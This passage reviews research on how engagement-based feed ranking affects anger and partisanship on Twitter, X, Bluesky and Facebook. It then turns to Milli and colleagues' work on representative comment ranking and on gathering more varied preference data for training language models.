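The raw changes are modest. Overall, anger rose by about a fifth of a step on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Among political tweets, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed at least slight anger, against 52% in the chronological feed. In the supplement to the preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, in case readers had misjudged the feelings of the people who wrote them. The pattern was similar, and the rise in anger among political tweets was even larger, at 1.47 SD.

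The team had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep users coming back. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions: anger rose by 0.27 SD, anxiety and happiness by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. The team counts this as its only failed hypothesis, but it had also predicted that the ranked tweets would express more happiness, and that increase was only 0.02 SD and not significant.

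Participants rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (0.06 SD), but they rated the political ones lower (−0.18 SD). They did not want 22% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 16% in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so on politics their behaviour conflicts with their stated wishes. The audit cannot show which kind of engagement is responsible, so it does not settle whether the 2021 model was right to treat replies as stronger evidence of value than clicks.

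Two details in the supplement make it harder to attribute all the differences between the feeds to engagement. Elon Musk's account appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, a gain more than eight times that of any other account. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds but only about 14 times in the ranked ones. News outlets post constantly, so they fill chronological feeds, and the ranked feeds may be more emotional partly because they contain fewer headlines.

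### Ranking by what people said they wanted

The team also used the survey answers to build a third feed for each participant, an exploratory step outside the registered plan. They scored the roughly twenty tweets the person had rated (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random.

This feed was much less angry and partisan than Twitter's, though still slightly more so than the chronological one. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and most of the drop in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% in Twitter's feed. The new feed also did not significantly improve how readers felt about the other side, compared with Twitter's.

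A small change to the scoring, taking half a point from tweets that express out-group animosity, dealt with much of this. A hostile tweet that the reader wants then scores 0.5, behind other wanted tweets but ahead of any the reader is indifferent to. The penalty only breaks ties, so readers get as many wanted tweets as before. It could still change the feed because people said they wanted nearly two-thirds of the tweets, often more than there were places for. The share of political tweets attacking the other side fell to 17%, and the feed did not become more one-sided.

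These are the effects of all three rankings relative to the chronological feed, in SD:

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference with tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

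The finding about one-sidedness differs from earlier work on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues. They defined in-groups by race or religion, and found that ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group while ranking by stated preference showed them less. They argued that quick, automatic behaviour carries biases that people would not endorse on reflection. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is different, because people may favour their own side deliberately. If so, asking people what they want will not remove that bias, and a ranking needs another rule, such as the tie-breaker, or the guarantees of a voice for each group that Milli later studied with others.

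The audit did not test whether people are better off with a feed they say they want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 experiment, compared recommendations based on what people actually choose with recommendations based on what they would ideally choose. People found the recommendations based on actual choices more tempting and enjoyable. But they felt their time was better spent with the ones based on ideal choices, and were more willing to pay for that service and use it again.

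### How far the audit's results reach

The re-ranking is the weakest part of the evidence because it used only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm. Readers might welcome civil tweets from the other side, but the pool may have contained few of them. A platform can choose from far more tweets, but it has survey answers for very few and would have to predict the rest, whereas the audit had the reader's own answer for every tweet.

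The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more often Democrats (56% compared with 43%). This matters less for the main political results, which held separately for left-leaning and right-leaning participants, except that the warmer feeling towards one's own side was not statistically significant among left-leaning participants.

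The audit also measured feeds at single moments. Over months, an algorithm can change which accounts people follow and what authors write, and both affect the chronological feed too. Comparing the two feeds would then miss part of the algorithm's influence.

Another audit from the same period seems to disagree with Milli and colleagues' about whether the algorithm showed left-leaning users more opposing views. In Milli and colleagues' data, right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the political tweets that left-leaning users saw in the chronological feed and 16% in the ranked one. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that the algorithm favoured like-minded accounts for left-leaning users. For the 51 participants on the far left, it amplified far-left accounts by about 22%. But that figure covers only accounts that the participants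 followed, while 43% of the ranked tweets in Milli and colleagues' audit came from accounts that the reader did not follow. Both findings could be true if the opposing tweets came mainly from accounts that users did not follow.

### Later studies of what feeds show

Because Twitter's code did several things at once, an outside audit could not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. A team led by William Brady avoided this problem by using Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders write their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, which describes the team's 2026 paper in Nature, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was reverse-chronological, and one reduced the share of posts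 that were toxic or came from very frequent posters.

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. This supports the audit's main finding, using an algorithm that had no hidden boosts for anyone. The experiment mostly measured exposure and perceptions. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other side, but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

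The audit did not show which kind of engagement was responsible. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, using the feeds of 715 American X users from September and October 2024. Participants rated how important nineteen basic values, such as tradition, caring and conformity to rules, were to them. The team then used a language model to classify each post by the values it expressed. They compared rankings of the values using rank correlations, which are 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

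The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (a correlation of 0.30), but the values the algorithm amplified did not (−0.15). The mismatch was much greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose correlation was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

Likes and reposts went to posts that fitted people's values:

| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
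| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which people argue with posts they object to, the algorithm counts the argument as interest, and it then shows them more such posts. This suggests that, at least for value-laden posts, a reply is weaker evidence of what someone values than the 2021 model implied.

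But the evidence for the loop is thin. The team recorded 961 engagement events from 149 people, and only about 65 of those events (6.8%) were replies. The study is also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the study some support in a public reply, reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", because angry replies led to more of the same. Bier added that X had changed this the month before by boosting the reply predictor fifteenfold for posts by friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If Bier is right, the 2024 data come from a feed that no longer exists, but the company had found the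 same loop that Epstein and colleagues inferred.

### Do feeds change attitudes?

A feed can show people more hostility without making them more hostile. The audit asked how readers felt right after each tweet, a reaction that may fade within minutes. Affective polarization, meaning dislike of the opposing party's supporters, is a more lasting attitude. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to test whether feed ranking affects it, replacing people's ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. The switch changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no significant effect on polarization over three months.

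This result does not contradict the audit, since the two studies measured different things. But it is evidence against the idea that the momentary reactions the audit recorded accumulate into lasting dislike. Milli and colleagues correctly reply that an experiment on individual users cannot capture how algorithms change what everyone writes, though their audit did not measure this either.

Another possibility is that switching an algorithm off does not undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. In this group, 25% of those who switched considered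 the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% compared with 8.0%), and people kept following such accounts after the algorithm was turned off. The audit could not measure this slow influence on the chronological feed, which may explain why the Meta experiment found no change in political opinions. However, it does not support the claim about polarization, because affective polarization did not change significantly in either direction.

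Changing only the hostile posts did have an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 for a ten-day experiment. They left the feeds unchanged for the first three days. A browser extension then used a language model to find posts that showed at least four of eight warning signs, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. It moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

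On a thermometer from 0 to 100, warmth towards the other party rose by 2.11 degrees when participants saw fewer hostile posts and fell by 2.48 when they saw more. Piccardi and colleagues equate this to roughly three years of change in American polarization. The estimates are imprecise, though, with both confidence intervals nearly reaching zero. Oddly, removing 91% of hostile posts changed warmth about as much as adding 23%. While scrolling, participants felt less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more, but neither effect was detectable after the experiment.

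Engagement did not change significantly in either group, which is encouraging for platforms that might adopt such a ranking. But the hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. This is some evidence against the theory that algorithms favour hostility because it attracts engagement, particularly as the audit found about as many political tweets in the ranked feed as in the chronological one.

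The longest of these experiments suggests that the benefits are small. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), whose more than forty co-authors include Milli, assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings that changed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 election. On average, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees. Participants spent about twenty seconds a day less on Facebook and about twenty seconds more on X. They also reported more negative experiences on social media, and their well-being did not measurably change.

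## Ranking comments and training models for people who disagree, 2025-2026

In the Twitter audit, each person could have a separate feed based on their own answers. A comment section has one list for everybody, so someone has to decide whose preferences count when readers want different things. Companies that train language models face the same decision. Milli took up this question at Meta. Their Foresight Institute profile gives their focus as "pluralistic alignment and collective governance of AI systems". Pluralistic alignment means building AI that can serve people whose values conflict.

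### A place for minorities among the top comments

News sites and social networks often use software that ranks civil comments higher. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* that these rankings can hide legitimate views. Civility classifiers, for instance, disproportionately flag comments written in African American English and comments about encounters with racism.

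Another common method, diverse approval, favors comments that appeal across groups. In one version, a comment's score is its approval rate in whichever group likes it least. Revel and colleagues construct a case with twelve people in two camps and three slots to fill. Each camp has a comment that most of its members like, but nobody in the other camp does, so both comments score zero. Three other comments appeal only to the same two people, one from each camp. Those three score above zero and fill the list, so the other ten people see nothing they like.

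The proposed remedy is justified representation, a rule that Haris Aziz and colleagues devised for electing committees. If a platform shows k comments to n people, any group of at least n/k people who all approve the same comment must include someone who approves at least one of the k comments shown.

With 12 people and 3 slots, a group needs four members to qualify. Suppose eight people approve A, B and C, and the other four approve only D. The three most-approved comments are A, B and C, with 24 approvals, but choosing them breaks the rule because the other four approve none of them. Replacing C with D satisfies the rule and lowers the total to 20. The price of justified representation is the best score without the rule divided by the best score with it, here 24/20, or 1.2.

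This is a weak guarantee. If one of the four also approved A, the original list would pass, although the other three would still see nothing they like. In an essay also titled *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) report that all but one of the lists they built under the weak rule also met a stronger one.

With this rule, a platform doesn't have to guess anyone's race or politics. The groups come from the approvals themselves, so they can differ between a post about a city budget and one about basketball. The essay also sets out the political ideal behind the work. Its writers think two standards of a citizens' assembly, civility and a hearing for every sizeable point of view, should guide the design of rankings, though they don't expect comment sections to match such an assembly.

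### What the rule costs

In the worst case, with k slots, the total score can fall by a factor of k for diverse approval. For a classifier that reads only the text, the factor has no upper limit, because the classifier may score the comments that some groups like close to zero.

The price is much lower when opinions fall into a few clusters. Suppose everyone belongs to one of g groups, and each group has a comment that all its members approve. Then g of the k slots are enough to show everyone a comment they approve, and the rest can go to the highest-scoring comments, so the price is at most k/(k − g). With eight slots and two groups, that is 8/6, or about 1.33.

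Finding the best list that satisfies the rule takes too much computation on a large platform, so the team used a shortcut called GreedyCC. It finds the comment liked by the most people who don't yet have one they like on the list, and adds it if at least n/k of those people like it. It repeats this until no comment qualifies, then fills the remaining slots by score. In the example above, it picks A, then D, then B or C.

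The team tried this on comments about campus protests, collected in two sessions in summer 2024 with about 300 Americans each. The sessions ran on Remesh, a service where people answer questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. For each of ten questions, the team chose eight comments by number of approvals, by diverse approval across left, centre and right, or by Google's Perspective classifiers, which score qualities such as nuance, curiosity and respect.

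| Ranked by | People with no comment they approve of | With GreedyCC | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective | 5% | 2% | 1.12 |

(The paper's text gives 4% and 1.18 for Perspective, but its figures for the ten questions average 5% and 1.12.)

The Perspective lists satisfied the rule on all ten questions before GreedyCC changed anything, compared with five for diverse approval and three for approvals. Revel and colleagues found this surprising, since the classifiers don't use data on who approves which comments. Reasoned and respectful comments may appeal to more kinds of people. But participants voted on only a few comments each, and Remesh's software predicted the rest of their votes. The team notes that the software may predict more agreement with longer comments, which also tend to score higher on Perspective.

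When a list already satisfies the rule, the true price is 1. GreedyCC can still lower the score, because it starts with the most widely approved comments without checking whether the highest-scoring list would pass. In the Perspective list for a question about how to limit inappropriate protests, it replaced two longer comments with "Crowd control; dialogue" and a call for body searches and metal detectors. The list's score fell by 14%, and the share of people who approved of nothing on it stayed at 1%. A platform could avoid this by checking the highest-scoring list first, but the example also shows that a comment can win wide approval without adding much to a discussion.

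Hostile comments are a more serious problem. If an eighth of the audience approves an abusive comment and nothing else, a platform with eight slots must show it, however low its civility score, because the rule takes priority over the score. If those people also approve a milder comment, the platform can show that one instead. The paper's aim is to protect legitimate viewpoints, but the rule has no test of legitimacy, so a platform would have to remove abusive comments before applying it.

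Most platforms would also have to infer approval from likes and upvotes, which again raises the problem of using engagement as evidence of what people want. Revel and colleagues warn that the guarantee could fail if these signals diverge from actual approval. They also leave open whether the audience should be everyone on the platform or only those who saw the post. They re-ranked old comments and did not test the method on live users.

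The rule also ignores order, so a minority's only comment could be ranked last of eight. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes a stricter goal for rankings. For example, a group that makes up a quarter of participants should get about a quarter of the places a reader sees, wherever the reader stops, provided its members agree on enough ideas to fill them.

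### When all the answers are alike

People with unusual views can write their own comments in a comment section, but raters who help train a language model can usually only choose among answers that a model has written. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the data cannot show who would have preferred a religious one.

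To find out how much people differ, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 15,000 adults, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and picked their favourite of four answers to each. For most requests, the answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

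People's choices varied widely within each country, though not much between countries. The team then gave the same requests to 21 language models from 2024 and early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the answers leaned secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people had scores within the models' range. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

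The 41% figure needs some caution because the main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the default reply from Meta's Llama model, one of the four answers offered. Those cases made up 61% of choices in the United States and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues explain that the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, which gave that side two options out of four. This is a fair reason, but the excluded answer was the kind the models usually give, and Americans chose it most often. With the default included, people's scores shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational.

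The exclusion also leaves little data on each person. About 14 of the 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, so an average American's score on each dimension rests on roughly three choices, while a model's score averages all the relevant requests. Even people choosing at random would have had scores spread widely around the middle, so the real differences between people are probably smaller than the scores suggest. This does not affect the finding that the models' answers were alike.

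### Asking for answers that differ

Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness. Because each run is independent, the set often lacks rare kinds of answers. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, a set of four contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.96^4, or about 15%. Zhang and colleagues measured averages of about 15% for traditional answers and 30% for survival values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it varies the wording more than the values.

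Training may be part of the cause. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier finding that standard alignment training made models' answers less varied and less like the spread of human answers. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that models have learned about other values but don't express them by default.

Their solution is to ask one model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival answer to 53%.

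They then tested whether a model could learn from the more varied sets. The requests came from PRISM, an earlier dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and language models. GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best fitted a given value, and the team trained Llama models on those choices. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, so 50% means no change. These are the results for the larger Llama model with one common training method, direct preference optimization:

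| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The varied answers did best in 31 of the 32 combinations of four methods, two model sizes and four values. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn GPT-4o's preferences when the candidates differ enough, but not that people would like the trained models more. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they showed the benefit for only two dimensions of value.

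### The Community Alignment dataset

The team used the new sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. They did not use the dataset in their training experiment, so that experiment did not test its effect on a model. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% come with the rater's written reasons. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers study disagreement about the same answers. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which gives researchers more data for tailoring a model to one person.

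The raters are less representative than the people in the survey. All of them had to know some English, many over 55 struggled with the software, and 69% of those in India were men. In the United States, 33% leaned left and 17% right. The team built a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education and did not try to balance it by politics. The instructions for generating the shared prompts ruled out politics, physical health and human rights, so the data on disagreement contain little about some of the subjects people disagree about most, although raters could raise them in their own prompts.

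A quick choice between four answers may not reflect what someone would want after thinking about it. *Positive Alignment* relays an argument that people construct preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are evidence for alignment rather than its target. The written explanations partly answer this objection, because they record why a person preferred an answer. Zhang and colleagues also say they are not recommending that models adopt every preference. They see the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step, and agree that personalization needs limits.

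*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) raises a different objection, that a model can offer many answers and still rely on one fixed set of categories. It describes training labels as a record of who had the authority to decide what mattered. The survey is open to this criticism because the researchers chose four candidate dimensions of value before asking anyone. They did first run a smaller study, with about 200 people in each country, in which participants could write the answers they wanted. The two dimensions in the main analysis stood out in that study, but the researchers acknowledge they may have missed others.

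Meta has an interest in both projects. The ranking paper lists a Meta affiliation for all five authors, and the dataset paper lists one for 14 of its 15. Meta runs comment sections, so it benefits from evidence that fair representation reduces engagement only slightly. It also has a chatbot, so it benefits from a cheap way to make the chatbot appeal to more people. But the Remesh data and Community Alignment are both public, so outsiders can check much of the work. Meta's own Llama models were also among those that gave overly similar answers.
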